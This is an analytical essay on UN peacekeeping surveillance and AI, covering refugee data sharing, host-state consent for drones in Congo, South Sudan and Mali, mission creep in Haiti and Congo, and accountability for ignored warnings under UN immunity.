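A sample of 24 cannot show how many refugees gave informed consent. The receipt refugees received after registration partly supports both sides. It had a box recording an answer on sharing data with Myanmar, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read, and one of those three found that staff had ticked "yes" without asking him. A UNHCR official also told Reuters in November 2018 that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted this selectively, but acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reported a statement in which the agency also said it had clear policies to keep the data safe.

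Some of the more serious claims rest on individual accounts. One man told Human Rights Watch that Myanmar had put him on a list of suspected militants, and he feared that its offer to take him back was a trap. Another said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if the family did not leave. As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to return to Myanmar.

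Under UNHCR's guidelines, staff were not supposed to share individual case information with a refugee's country of origin. In this case the information went to the country of refuge, which passed it on. A peacekeeping mission that gives a list of witnesses to a cooperative ministry takes a similar risk, because it cannot be sure who will receive the list next.

### How the rules hold up

UNHCR's own policy already prohibited much of what Human Rights Watch criticised. It required a full data protection impact assessment before the agency entered such an arrangement. Staff carried out several risk assessments instead, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that they had considered Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. A former senior UNHCR official said that the agency generally did not carry out full assessments.

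The United Nations (2024) has since issued a data protection policy for its Secretariat, which includes peacekeeping missions. It covers routine reporting, which the 2019 intelligence policy does not. The new policy protects anyone who could be identified indirectly, including by combining a record with other available data, so it would cover the teacher in the earlier example. It also covers information that identifies nobody but could endanger a group, such as the map of unprotected villages. Before an office uses AI to process such data, or merges datasets on a significant scale, its head must assess the possible harm.

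That person may also be the one who wants the new tool. They can consult the UN's chief privacy officer but don't have to. The officer can still review a project without being asked, and the UN's inspectors can audit it. The policy does not always require consent, because carrying out a mandate is a sufficient legal basis for processing personal data. A mission can't ask everyone who appears in a drone image for consent, but this rule gives civilians little say.

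The sharing rules in the Secretariat's policy are weaker than they first appear. One section allows the transfer of personal data outside the UN only if the recipient protects it to an equivalent standard, but a later section requires only "reasonable efforts" to ensure this, for example through an agreement. UNHCR had an agreement with Bangladesh that it said included measures to reduce the risks. A similar agreement might well satisfy the Secretariat's policy, and the data could still end up with the government that people had fled.

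There is also a conflict over how long to keep records. The United Nations wants offices to delete personal data they no longer need, except in records of historical value. Its Department of Peace Operations assumes that all intelligence products have permanent historical value. Archives can help hold perpetrators to account years later, but they also keep sources at risk after the mission has left.

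For contingents, the problem is mainly enforcement. The 2019 policy already required them to handle data under UN rules, but five years later Druet still described reach-back as common practice.

### When keeping information back costs lives

Withholding information can also get people killed. Suppose a mission learns that an armed group will attack a village on Saturday. The mission's nearest available patrol is two days away, but the national army has a post 40 minutes from the village. If the mission keeps quiet to protect its source, the host State cannot meet its own duty to protect the villagers, and they may die. Oksamytna points out that collecting data without using it can also cause harm, and recommends sharing data with host-state partners, under safeguards, for prediction and joint planning.

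Often the mission can share the warning without the full report. The army needs to know the village and the day, but not who heard about the plan or how. Withholding those details won't protect the source if only a few people knew of the attack. The mission could then warn several neighbouring villages, though a vaguer warning is easier to ignore. If the soldiers are the danger, or are likely to tip off the attackers, the mission should not tell them. It would have to rely on its own troops or warn the villagers directly.

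An officer who worries mostly about leaks will tend to share too little, and this would be hard to detect from the UN's records. The 2019 policy requires missions to register each time they share intelligence with outsiders, but its rules on sharing do not require them to record a refusal. If a village is attacked after an officer decided not to warn the army, investigators may find no record of that decision.

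## How host-state consent limits surveillance and AI

The host government, which may receive a mission's warnings, also has a large say in how the mission gathers the information behind them. It can refuse a drone, leave a flight request unanswered or ask the whole mission to leave. South Sudan and Mali have used this power while UN staff were documenting abuses by their soldiers. Such decisions affect both the data an AI model receives and any patrol sent in response to its warnings.

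### Permission at every step

Consent starts with the government's agreement to host a mission. During the Cold War, when most missions were deployed between states, the UN sought the consent of all the main parties. Since the 1990s, missions have mostly worked in civil wars, where the law requires only the host State's consent, as Duursma, Bara and colleagues explain in *UN Peacekeeping at 75* (2023). Rebel groups and the people living in territory they hold therefore have no formal say over UN drones flying above it.

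The UN and the host State also sign a status-of-forces agreement, the treaty that sets the mission's legal position, immunities and freedom of movement. The agreement formally lets peacekeepers travel where they need to, but in practice a surveillance drone needs several more permissions. Customs officers have to let it into the country, the mission normally has to agree radio frequencies with the government for its controls and video link, and each flight needs clearance.

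In South Sudan, the UN mission (UNMISS) sends details of its patrols and flights to the Joint Verification and Monitoring Mechanism, a body it shares with the national army, and waits for an acknowledgement. Officials can therefore stop a patrol without refusing it, by delaying or withholding the acknowledgement. The United Nations (2026) recorded 124 ground and air patrols cancelled in the first half of October 2025, mostly because acknowledgements came late or not at all.

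An acknowledgement doesn't guarantee safe passage either. On 19 January 2026, security forces at the airstrip in Bor searched a contingent's equipment and seized 12 cases of ammunition, although the mechanism had acknowledged the movement and the paperwork was complete. They pointed guns at peacekeepers and assaulted one of them. The UN got the ammunition back after 52 days (United Nations, 2026).

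The Secretary-General's reports list 571 incidents related to the agreement in the last three months of 2025, or about six a day. The most recent count, in the United Nations' *Secretary General's Report on the situation in South Sudan* (2026), was 86 over roughly three months, or about one a day. Of these, 84 were movement restrictions by government authorities. Budget cuts had reduced the mission's protection patrols by an estimated 30 to 40 percent where it was withdrawing troops and by 60 to 70 percent where it was closing bases. But incidents fell by more than 80 percent, a larger drop than in patrols, so the government probably did become less obstructive.

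All these permissions come from the government, and one does not imply another. South Sudan has hosted UNMISS since 2011 but has refused it drones. Government permission for a drone also does not show that the people under it agree, especially where the government is fighting part of its own population. A displaced family may want a camera overhead at night, while a herder may fear that the army will get the pictures. UNMISS already holds meetings on early warning, which involved 715 people in six states in the latest reporting period. It could use them to explain what a tool collects and ask for objections. This would fall short of consent, but it would give some of the people observed a say.

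### Congo accepts drones

Congo's government wanted drones because they would watch its enemies. In January 2013, Ladsous, the UN's peacekeeping chief, told the Security Council that the mission planned to deploy three drones in the east, according to Reuters' *Rwanda opposes use of drones by the UN in eastern Congo* (2013). Rwanda, which had just joined the Council, objected most strongly. Its deputy ambassador said it was unwise to use a device so little was known about, and that Africa should not become "a laboratory for intelligence devices from overseas", as DW's *UN drones in Congo?* reported.

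Rwanda also had a reason to dislike drone surveillance of that border. UN experts had accused it of sending weapons and troops across to the M23 rebels, which it denied. Uganda faced similar accusations but cautiously supported the drones, provided they respected sovereignty and did not take part in combat, according to Creamer Media's *Kinshasa, Kampala back UN plan for eastern Congo drones* (2013).

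The United States said that drones would need the consent of the countries where the mission operated, according to The East African's *US backs plans for drones in DR Congo* (2013). The mission operated only in Congo, so Rwanda could object as a Council member, but its consent was not required. Two weeks after Ladsous's briefing, a Council letter let the plan go ahead. Africa Realities' *UN Security Council allows drones* (2013), a repost of a news-agency story, quotes the letter as saying that this was "without prejudice" to the UN's wider discussion of the legal, financial and technical questions, so the Council approved this deployment without settling a general rule.

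The objections seem to have caused little delay compared with the ten months or so the mission then needed to get a drone into the air. RUSI's *Drones in the Service of Peace* reports that Rwanda, China and Russia also worried about where the intelligence would end up. Their concern was reasonable, since contingents in later missions sent data to their own capitals.

### South Sudan refuses them

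In June 2015, Ladsous told the Council that South Sudan's government, and President Salva Kiir personally, had repeatedly refused drones and attack helicopters that the UN wanted for protecting displaced people. Kiir's spokesman replied that the country had no terrorists and so did not need drones, according to VOA's *South Sudan*. He told Eye Radio that the issue was sovereignty. The authorities had also announced that week that they would treat UN staff caught taking photographs as spies. The spokesman said this applied only to pictures of soldiers and military sites, but human rights officers in a civil war often need to record those.

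Four months later the Council asked the Secretary-General to make drones a priority for the mission. South Sudan's ambassador said that requesting them without consulting his government would "invite controversy". The UN could not bring the aircraft into the country without the government's agreement, according to Fox News' *UN Security Council wants peacekeeping drones in South Sudan, which rejects them*. Radio Tamazuj's *South Sudan rejected UN request to deploy aerial drones* reported that missions in Mali, Congo and the Central African Republic had permission to use drones at the time.

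The dispute returned in October 2025, when the mission was already shrinking for lack of money. In a diplomatic note, the government demanded that UNMISS immediately ground every aircraft with surveillance cameras and cut its international troops by 70 percent, according to KT Press' *South Sudan issues stringent new demands to UN peacekeeping mission* (2025). Lacroix told the Council that the government's conditions could threaten the mission itself, according to *Statement by Under-Secretary-General for UN Peace Operations, Jean-Pierre Lacroix*. South Sudan answered that the conditions were only proposals and that the UN had planned the cuts without consulting it, according to Sudans Post's *UN security chief to brief council on grounded aircraft* (2026).

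By then the government had grounded four UN aircraft. Its foreign minister alleged illegal surveillance and smuggling, and said two of the planes carried advanced surveillance and recording systems. The mission told Newsday it used all its aircraft only to carry out its mandate. Both statements could be partly true, because a camera used to look for armed men near a village will also film the army.

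It is hard to say how many attacks the missing drones would have detected, especially since drones in Congo had a mixed record. The cancelled patrols are a clearer loss. Delays to troop rotations and equipment also cost money, and UN officials warned in December 2025 that the mission could run out of funds by March.

### Mali closes its airspace, then the mission

Mali let the UN use drones for years. German Heron drones flew from Gao, and by July 2020 they had logged more than 11,500 hours in over 1,200 flights, according to Military Africa. After the army took power, permission became harder to get. While the government reorganised its approval process, the UN mission, MINUSMA, suspended all its flights inside the country except medical evacuations.

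In August 2022 Mali's government refused entry to a passenger flight due to bring in about 140 German soldiers and take 100 home. It had formally lifted a ban on such rotations less than two weeks earlier, according to the Bundeswehr's *MINUSMA* (2022). Germany then suspended its reconnaissance for the mission, according to AFP's *Germany suspends military operations in Mali* (2022). A government can therefore stop surveillance without mentioning it, by keeping out the people who run it. Ground patrols resumed in September, but that autumn Mali was also refusing flights by the Heron drones. Germany's defence ministry called its work "considerably restricted". Members of the German parliament said in a Bundestag paper that Mali's conditions made the drones impossible to use in practice.

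Mali's government said it feared espionage, especially by France. In April 2022 a French drone filmed soldiers covering bodies with sand near a base at Gossi that France had just handed over. France said the soldiers were Russian mercenaries trying to frame it for a massacre. Mali accused France of "spying" and "subversion", according to *French army rejects Mali's spying accusation*. Although the drone was not the UN's, the case showed Mali's rulers how aerial footage could implicate their partners. In its reports, the UN was also accusing Malian soldiers and Russian mercenaries of killing civilians, which Mali's foreign minister denied, according to The African Mirror.

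The UN Security Council ended the mission's mandate in Mali in June 2023 at the military government's request, according to UN News' *Government urged to support safe withdrawal of UN Mission from Mali* (2023). The mission's head told the Council that the mission then had to send home 12,947 uniformed personnel and move about 5,500 sea containers. The dispute over flights was only one part of a wider break, so the mission's end cannot be attributed to drones. When the mission withdrew, it lost its drones, its patrols and its contacts in the villages together.

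### What member states agreed in 2026

The UN Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, in which member states negotiate recommendations on peacekeeping, addressed both drones and software in its 2026 report. Paragraph 104 states that drones require "necessary authorization and clearance from host States". The sentence ends a passage about drones that carry medical supplies, so a lawyer could argue that it applies only to those. But its wording covers every unmanned aircraft in a peacekeeping operation, and a government reluctant to admit supply drones is unlikely to be more willing to admit drones with cameras.

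In paragraph 111, the committee sets a looser condition for technology in general. It encourages the UN and contributing countries to support tools that meet practical needs in the field, with due respect for the host State's sovereignty, and stresses the need for consultations with member states and host countries. A government that has to authorise a drone can refuse. The duty to consult on an AI model is weaker, because the UN could go ahead despite the government's objections. The committee also asked for a report on the potential use of AI, but only for the safety and security of personnel. It did not specify what a host State may demand when a mission uses AI to assess threats to civilians.

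### When government soldiers are the threat

Consent causes the most trouble when the government's own forces attack civilians. In South Sudan, UNMISS attributed 17 percent of the incidents of killing, injury and abduction in its latest report to government security forces and 57 percent to community militias or civil defence groups. But it attributed to the national army 163 of 220 grave violations against children, a category that includes recruitment as soldiers. Both the government and its critics can cite these figures in their favour. Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council Should Resist South Sudan Attempt to Undermine Peacekeepers* (2025) describes air attacks in which government forces used improvised incendiary weapons.

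In a hypothetical example, a model flags a village in an opposition area because army units are gathering nearby. To send a helicopter with a camera, the mission submits a flight request to the joint mechanism. The army now knows which village the UN is worried about and roughly when the helicopter will come. It can delay approval until its operation is over, or allow the flight and attack the next day. It may also call off the attack because it knows the UN is watching, in which case the request protects the village even before the helicopter takes off.

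The mission could hide its suspicions by requesting regular flights over many villages, so that one more request would reveal little. The flights would also give it information about places it rarely hears from. But visiting ten villages to disguise its interest in one would take ten times the flying hours, and UNMISS has been losing capacity.

Refused flights, like closed bases, leave gaps in the incident database. The mission should record the place and date of each refusal, so that analysts can distinguish a quiet district from one that was closed to the mission. Several refusals in one area might be a warning sign, since an army may close an area before it attacks. They would be a weak sign, though, because officials also refuse access for other reasons. In July 2026, for example, officials on one road turned back a UN security team because of a state insurance levy.

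The Security Council can't easily overrule such a government. In April 2026 the Council urgently called on South Sudan to end all obstruction, but China and Russia abstained. China said the text put undue pressure on the government, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2820 (2026)* (2026). The protection policy allows peacekeepers to confront government troops, but government officials control the peacekeepers' fuel, food imports and flights home.

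### What to tell the government

Many people in the UN favour telling a host State about every monitoring tool, including what it collects and who sees the results. The ban on clandestine collection and paragraph 111 both support this. Anita Kiki Gbeho, the head of UNMISS, told a meeting with South Sudanese commanders in July 2026 that "transparency builds trust", according to the mission's *Top UN envoy in South Sudan reaffirms partnership*. Officials who discover a sensor for themselves will probably take it for espionage, whatever its purpose, and may then ground aircraft that also carry patients or food.

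However, openness has not reliably earned permission. The UN asked openly for drones in South Sudan in 2015 and did not get them, and complete paperwork did not protect the ammunition at Bor. Soldiers who know what a sensor can detect may also learn to avoid it. The mission can limit this risk by keeping its description of the sensors general. A ministry can reasonably expect to know that an aircraft has an infrared camera, but it doesn't need to know which villages the mission will film next week.

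The mission could also disclose a tool but withhold some of its output, such as details that identify witnesses, risk scores for individual villages, and assessments that name army units. Soldiers planning an attack would learn from this output who had talked and which places the UN was watching. Local staff are also at risk. In December 2025, armed men in uniform seized a UNMISS language assistant during a patrol in Wau, and a member of the army killed him. Nothing published links his death to leaked data, but soldiers willing to kill a UN employee could also kill a villager named in a report.

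Governments have serious objections to such secrecy. They can't act on warnings or answer accusations that are kept from them, even if an accusation rests on a software error. A host State may also see the practice as biased. Duursma and colleagues note that host States have already accused the UN of bias when it applied its due diligence policy, which restricts UN support for abusive forces.

A mission can also reveal its suspicions by withholding warnings. If it normally shares warnings with the army but shares none about one district, the commander there may guess that he is the suspect. To prevent this, the mission could decide in advance which kinds of output it will never share and apply the rule everywhere. It might give the ministry monthly summaries for every district but never a score for a village. But the mission then couldn't warn the army about rebel attacks on villages that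 the army could have saved. If it made an exception for urgent warnings about rebels, a commander who received none might again guess that he was the suspect.

No rule avoids both problems, but it still seems better for the mission to disclose its tools fully and publish a fixed list of the outputs it withholds than to decide case by case. The government would know what was being withheld and could object before a crisis, and an officer would not have to invent a policy when a warning arrives.

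### Software that needs no flight permission

An AI system in New York that analyses satellite images, online news and social media needs no customs clearance or flight permission from the host State. The UN already uses open satellite data to track water scarcity in West and Central Africa, according to the Challenges Forum. The same method could show burnt villages near army bases, which governments would welcome much less. Paragraph 104 would not apply, because nothing flies in the host State's airspace. Paragraph 111 would still call for consultation, but the government could not block the analysis by withholding a permit.

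A host government could still interfere with monitoring. It can shut down the internet in a district, which removes the social media posts the model relies on. Radio monitoring also depends partly on the government. FM signals rarely carry much beyond 100 kilometres, so a mission needs receivers in the country for any station that doesn't stream online. A government that can't refuse a tool may also deny visas, ground unrelated flights or expel the mission. The Challenges Forum expects monitoring tools to raise questions of consent and sovereignty wherever the UN buys them. It adds that AI products sold to improve the "targeting" of protection operations may already have helped someone commit atrocities elsewhere, which would give a host State and its people a fair reason to object to the supplier.

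Remote analysis is harder for the people observed to notice than a drone or a patrol. Someone who calls a radio station to complain about soldiers may not expect the UN to store and translate the call. The Forum warns that host populations could become "test grounds" for new technology. An analyst in New York is also less likely than a liaison assistant to learn that a post is a joke.

Most importantly, the UN can analyse an area remotely without the host state's consent, but it needs that consent to send peacekeepers there. The UN could use a model to warn of an attack in South Sudan without flying any of its aircraft, but a patrol sent in response would still have to pass the army's checkpoints. On 19 June 2026, soldiers or officials at one of these checkpoints, in Wau, stopped a UNMISS patrol that held valid papers. The UN could still watch villages in Mali by satellite, but it has had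 no peacekeepers there to send since the end of 2023.

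## How tools bought for protection get used for other purposes

Governments that refuse UN drones often suspect that the mission will use them for more than protecting civilians. They have some reason to, because missions have repeatedly found new uses for tools they already had. This is known as mission creep, the gradual extension of a mission, or of a tool it uses, beyond the purposes first authorised. It can happen when the Security Council widens the mandate, or when staff put a tool to a new use under the existing one.

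New tasks for a mission and new uses for its protection tools make each other more likely. New tasks bring in people who want to use the tools, and a tool that works well on a new task strengthens the case for giving the mission more work of that kind.

### Gang raids in Haiti

The UN sent a mission to Haiti in 2004 to restore security and, within its capabilities, protect civilians. Armed gangs controlled Cité Soleil, a slum of about 300,000 people in the capital. On 22 June 2005 the Security Council urged the mission to get its Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) working, so that soldiers, police and civilian staff could pool their information.

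Two weeks later, UN troops raided the compound of a gang leader known as Dread Wilmé. The mission reported firing 22,700 cartridges, 78 grenades and 5 mortar shells, according to Wills, in *Use of Deadly Force by Peacekeepers Operating Outside of Armed Conflict Situations*. Many of the surrounding homes were thin metal shacks. The UN counted five dead, Wilmé and four associates. The Independent's *UN admits civilians may have died in Haiti peacekeeping raid* reports that witnesses put the toll at up to 23 and that the mission admitted civilians may have died. The mission's chief of operations at the time later denied that its troops had directly killed any civilians and blamed gang clashes that evening, according to Dorn (2018), in *Protecting civilians with force*. But one resident, whose wife and two young sons died, said that UN troops had fired into his house.

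The JMAC was too new to have played much part in that raid, but it became central to a second campaign, from December 2006 to March 2007. *Intelligence-led Peacekeeping* (Dorn, 2009) describes how it compiled "target packages" for arrests alongside its usual longer-term analysis. One package recorded when a gang leader visited a restaurant, whom he ate with and where the tables stood. To choose between targets, staff sometimes scored each one on six criteria, including how easy it was to reach and what effect an arrest would have.

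Senior leaders approved the raids. After talks with the gangs failed and a series of child kidnappings caused public outrage, President René Préval told the gangs to "surrender or die" and privately asked the UN to act. The head of mission, Edmond Mulet, who had been pressing for tougher action for months according to *Haiti* (Dziedzic and Perito 2008), then ordered a plan. It is less clear that anyone approved the JMAC's move from analysis to targeting. The mission did not write its own guidelines on how the JMAC and the operations centre should divide their work until November 2007, months after the main raids.

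By March 2007 the mission had regained control of Cité Soleil, and the arrests eventually reached about 800. A UN official reported 11 confirmed deaths between December and June, seven of them gang members. That count is probably too low. According to The Independent, one resident said he had counted 10 bodies after a single raid in December, and the force commander later told Dorn that he had tried to limit casualties to "several a day". In a 2008 survey of residents, 52 percent said that relatives, friends or neighbours had been killed or wounded in the fighting, though most did not know who had fired. Several respondents may have been referring to the same victim, so we can't calculate a death toll from the survey. Still, 97 percent of respondents thought the crackdown was justified.

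Dorn defends the raids as protection of civilians by force, and the survey suggests that most residents would have agreed. On that view the purpose had changed little, but an office set up to pool and analyse information was now helping to choose whom to arrest. In October 2007 the Council added land border patrols to the mandate, and Dorn expected the mission to use the intelligence structures it had built against the gangs to fight trafficking too. The security gains did not last, and Rutenbar (2026), in *Peace operations in Haiti*, describes public appeals in March 2025 warning that the capital was about to fall to gangs.

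### Drones and the intervention brigade in Congo

Protecting civilians was itself a later use of the UN's drones in Congo. The mission first asked for drones in 2008 to warn its own troops of attacks and protect convoys, according to The Global Observatory's *UN Peacekeeping Deploys Unarmed Drones to Eastern Congo* (2013). By the time the Security Council let the plan go ahead in January 2013, the UN was also presenting the drones as a way to protect civilians.

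In March 2013 the Council authorised an intervention brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to attack armed groups. The force commander, Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, had led the UN troops in Haiti during the 2007 raids. UN News' *Military chief foreshadows arrival of Intervention Brigade and “drones” at UN mission* reported that he briefed the Council on using drones to gather information on these groups. After the drones arrived that December, the brigade used them for "target verification". According to ADF, once commanders had located an enemy position on the ground, they called in a drone to check that the position was not in a civilian area. If it was clear, they could send attack helicopters.

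The Council approved the drones two months before it approved the brigade, knowing that the drones would watch armed groups. ADF does not mention any separate decision to use the drones in preparations for an attack. The mission also used them to track illegal mining and check road conditions.

Verifying targets can save civilians if it stops an attack on a camp where families live, but ADF doesn't report how many attacks the brigade called off for this reason. The practice also meant that people who saw a drone could not tell whether it was looking for threats to their village or preparing an attack nearby.

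Between May 2014 and January 2015, 438 members of the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu armed group, surrendered to UN and Congolese forces. According to ADF's *La République démocratique du Congo sert de banc d’essai*, mission leaders partly credited fighters' belief that the drones had given peacekeepers an advantage. If so, the drones may have protected civilians by weakening the group. The M23 rebels' defeat a few months earlier could also have persuaded fighters to surrender, so it is hard to say how much the drones contributed.

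### Intelligence for the mission's own safety in Mali

There is less evidence from Mali. Attackers killed 174 peacekeepers there in ten years, according to *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence*, and commanders understandably wanted to know where the next attack on their troops would come from. ASIFU, the mission's intelligence unit, had a much broader remit, but requests from military leaders shifted its work towards the safety of the mission and the jihadist groups threatening it. There appears to be no public breakdown of analysts' time or drone flights, so the size of the shift is unclear.

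Using protection tools for other purposes may not have needed anyone's approval. The UN had no intelligence policy until 2017. The policy it adopted that year, partly because of the attacks in Mali, lists the safety of UN personnel alongside the protection of civilians. Commanders could change the priorities by asking for one kind of report more often than another.

Protecting UN convoys and protecting civilians overlap when the group that ambushes convoys also raids villages. But analysts who mainly study threats to convoys will learn most about the main roads. A local militia that never attacks the UN may get little attention, even if it kills many villagers.

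### How a new use takes over

Suppose a mission pays a fixed price for drones that can fly 60 hours a week. The staff who work on protecting civilians need 40 hours in a normal week, leaving 20 unused. A military unit asks for the spare hours, and refusing would seem wasteful. Within a few months the unit plans its operations around those flights. Then the threat to villages grows and the protection staff need 55 hours, which would leave the unit only 5.

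| | Hours protection staff need | Hours they get | Hours the military unit gets | Idle hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| After the unit's request | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| When threats increase | 55 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The protection staff are now 15 hours short, although nobody has decided that the military operations matter more. To get those hours back, they would have to persuade a commander to change a plan. The military unit can name a target and a date, while the protection staff may have only a rumour about a district. The unit can also cite captured weapons when the drone contract comes up for renewal, but the protection staff have little to count when an attack is prevented.

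The original task is even easier to displace if nobody defined it properly. Sarfati found that the UN's Department of Peace Operations too often deploys a new tool before working out how it can help protect civilians. When that happens, staff who lose flying hours can't point to a written purpose that gives them priority.

### Why AI makes this easier

Several offices can use the same model on the same day, so the protection staff may never learn that another office has a copy. They would at least notice if another office took a drone, because they could not use it in the meantime.

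Changing a tool's purpose may take little work. The incident database SAGE records demonstrations as well as attacks. An analyst with a model that predicts attacks on villages could retrain it on the entries for demonstrations, using the same data on population, geography and past unrest. Missions have a legitimate interest in such forecasts. In Haiti, the JMAC warned mission leaders about possible unrest, and the head of mission sometimes used its work to brief the president on the political causes of the unrest. But a government that receives a forecast of protests could use it to arrest the organisers in advance.

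Ranking suspects takes more work because it requires information about individuals. Patrol reports and JMAC profiles contain some of it, and a language model could extract the names, meetings and family ties. It could then fill in a scoring sheet like the one in Haiti for hundreds of people.

A model that worked well for villages could still do great harm when applied to people. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 men, 20 are planning attacks. A model that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would list 16 attackers and 499 innocent men. A false alarm about a village usually wastes a patrol, but these 499 men could be arrested or have their homes raided.

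The ranking would also depend on whom the mission already knew about. Dziedzic and Perito report that the main target in the operations before the raids on Cité Soleil was a gang leader known as Roudy, because the JMAC had the best information on him. A model trained on the same files would tend to rank people with long records higher, whether or not they were the most dangerous. A mission can also misunderstand precise information. Dorn describes a case in Haiti in which UN analysts thought a gang leader was building cubicles to imprison torture victims. Troops fired heavily on the site, but the cubicles were latrines built by aid groups.

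None of these cases involved AI, and there is no known example of a mission turning a protection model into a list of suspects.

### The case for flexible use

Peacekeepers cannot reach the villages they are supposed to protect unless they can travel safely. The expert panel that advised the United Nations on technology in 2014 called analysed surveillance data a "powerful force protection and intelligence tool" and wanted missions to have it without delay. It also makes no sense to leave a drone idle when it could help someone. The drone crew that found survivors on Lake Kivu was on a training flight, and no sensible rule would have required it to ask permission before guiding rescuers to the boat.

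The panel also argued that peacekeepers do not lose their impartiality by being better informed. That is true, but impartiality also depends on whether a mission uses the information against abusive government forces as readily as against armed groups. Haiti's police were accused of serious abuses during these years. In August 2005 they allegedly fired into a crowd at a football match, and the head of the mission's human rights section estimated that at least nine people died, according to Wills. Yet the target packages that Dorn describes all concern gangs, and Haitian police officers helped make the arrests. The mission distrusted the police, sometimes enough to take their phones before an operation, but it still used its intelligence to support them.

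Using a tool to keep peacekeepers safe is easier to defend than using it to choose targets, because target selection uses the mission's information to support one side's campaign. A warning about a bomb on a road favours neither side, and its main drawback is the time it takes from other work. By the same standard, a model would be impartial if it flagged threats from government soldiers as readily as threats from rebels, and if the mission acted on both.

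### What limits might work

**Purpose limitation** bars the use of data for a new purpose without fresh justification. The UN's intelligence policy contains a loose version. *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence* summarises it as allowing missions to acquire information only to improve situational awareness, keep UN personnel safe and inform the protection of civilians. "Situational awareness" covers almost anything that happens in a country, including a protest. The UN version would probably have allowed the main new uses in Haiti, Congo and Mali, and it limits what information missions collect more clearly than how they later use it.

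A narrower purpose would be more useful. A mission could permit a model only to estimate the risk of attacks on civilians in each locality over the next four weeks. It could keep names out of the training data and block any output about individuals. But an analyst with access to the reports used to train that model could build another one, so the limit would have to cover the data as well.

Permission to use a tool could expire after six months unless someone renews it. Mission mandates already work roughly this way. In Haiti, the Security Council had to renew the mandate repeatedly, which gave it regular chances to cut tasks, but several renewals added work instead. An expiry date would help more if the office using the tool had to show how much of that use had gone to protecting civilians. It would also force the mission to check whether a model trained on old attacks still worked. However,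 permission could lapse during a crisis if staff had no time to renew it.

A mission could require someone outside the office that wants a new use to approve it. The Haiti raids show why this independence matters, since Mulet ordered the campaign he had long argued for. The UN's data protection policy lacks this safeguard, since the office head who wants an AI tool may also assess its risks. For urgent threats to life, such as a convoy driving towards an ambush, staff could act first and report the new use within a day or two.

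The UN has sometimes kept limits in place against the wishes of its own officers. In Haiti, headquarters kept the mission's helicopters unarmed for fear of civilian casualties, although some officers wanted to fire from the air. The mission also did not intercept gang members' phone calls, which some soldiers saw as a serious handicap. This second limit did not apply to every mission. According to Dorn, the UN mission in Congo was intercepting signals in the same period.

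Missions have worked under the UN's broad purpose rule since 2017. There appears to be no published example of a mission that set an expiry date for a surveillance or analysis tool, or required independent approval each time another office wanted to use it. The closest equivalent in these cases was during the Haiti raids, when headquarters asked for reviews of completed operations, partly to judge how far the mission was going in its use of force. Such reviews could improve later raids, but they came too late for people who had already been hurt.

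## Who answers for a wrong or ignored warning

When a mission fails to act on a warning, several people and organisations may be at fault. Each answers to a different authority, and hardly any answer to the victims.

In the earlier example, armed men told traders to leave before the weekend. Suppose a language model summarises the liaison assistant's report as "tension at the market" and omits the deadline. A forecasting model then ranks the town 14th among 20 places at risk. An analyst could open the original report but doesn't. The force commander still orders a patrol as a precaution, but the contingent commander phones his government, which advises him not to go. The patrol stays at its base, and on Saturday the armed men kill 12 people.

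| Who | Possible fault | Who could impose a penalty | Where the families could turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN | Relied on a model that drops deadlines | Member states, through mandates and budgets | The UN itself, but no national court |
| Contributing country | Advised against the patrol | Its own courts and parliament | Its courts, if it directed the refusal |
| Contingent commander | Disobeyed the force commander | His own country | Prosecutors in that country |
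| Analyst | Did not check the summary | The UN, as employer | The UN, since officials are normally immune for official acts |
| Software supplier | Sold a faulty model | The UN, under its contract | Possibly a court in the supplier's country |

The supplier's position is the least certain. Its contract is with the UN, so the families would have to persuade a court that it also owed a duty to them. They would then have to show that a better summary would have saved lives, even though the force commander ordered a patrol without one.

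### Why national courts can't try the UN

A 1946 treaty, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, makes the UN immune from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives that immunity. Without this protection, a host government could use its courts to stop a mission from reporting on the government's soldiers. In return, the UN must provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as a claim for injuries in a traffic accident.

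Victims of the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers started in Haiti argued that the UN loses its immunity if it offers no such settlement. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument. The treaty names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the judges took this to exclude any other. They also found no conditional wording, such as "if" or "provided that", linking immunity to the duty to settle claims, and gave weight to the US government's reading of the treaty, which matched their own. The victims had also sued Ban Ki-moon and Edmond Mulet, the former head of mission who ordered the Cité Soleil raids. The lower court found both men immune because they held diplomatic positions when the case began.

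The UN can therefore keep its immunity even when it fails to settle a claim. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on this problem. On 29 May 2026 it adopted draft guidelines on disputes involving international organisations, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the commission, wants them to give effect to both immunity and private parties' right to seek justice. But the commission has adopted the guidelines only on first reading, and such guidelines do not bind the UN.

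### What the Dutch courts decided about Srebrenica

Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica could not sue the UN, so they sued the Netherlands, which had sent troops to serve under it. The Security Council had declared the Bosnian town a safe area in 1993. The UN's force commander estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council chose a "light option" of around 7,600, backed by the threat of air power. A Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, was guarding Srebrenica when Bosnian Serb forces captured it on 11 July 1995. About 25,000 people fled to the Dutch base and the area around it. Over the next two days, the Serb forces separated the men from their families, took them away and murdered them.

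The Mothers of Srebrenica foundation and ten individuals sued the UN and the Netherlands in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the UN was immune, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that this did not violate the right to a fair trial. That left the Netherlands as the only defendant. In its final ruling, *Mothers of Srebrenica* (2019), the Supreme Court had to decide which of Dutchbat's actions were attributable to the Dutch state.

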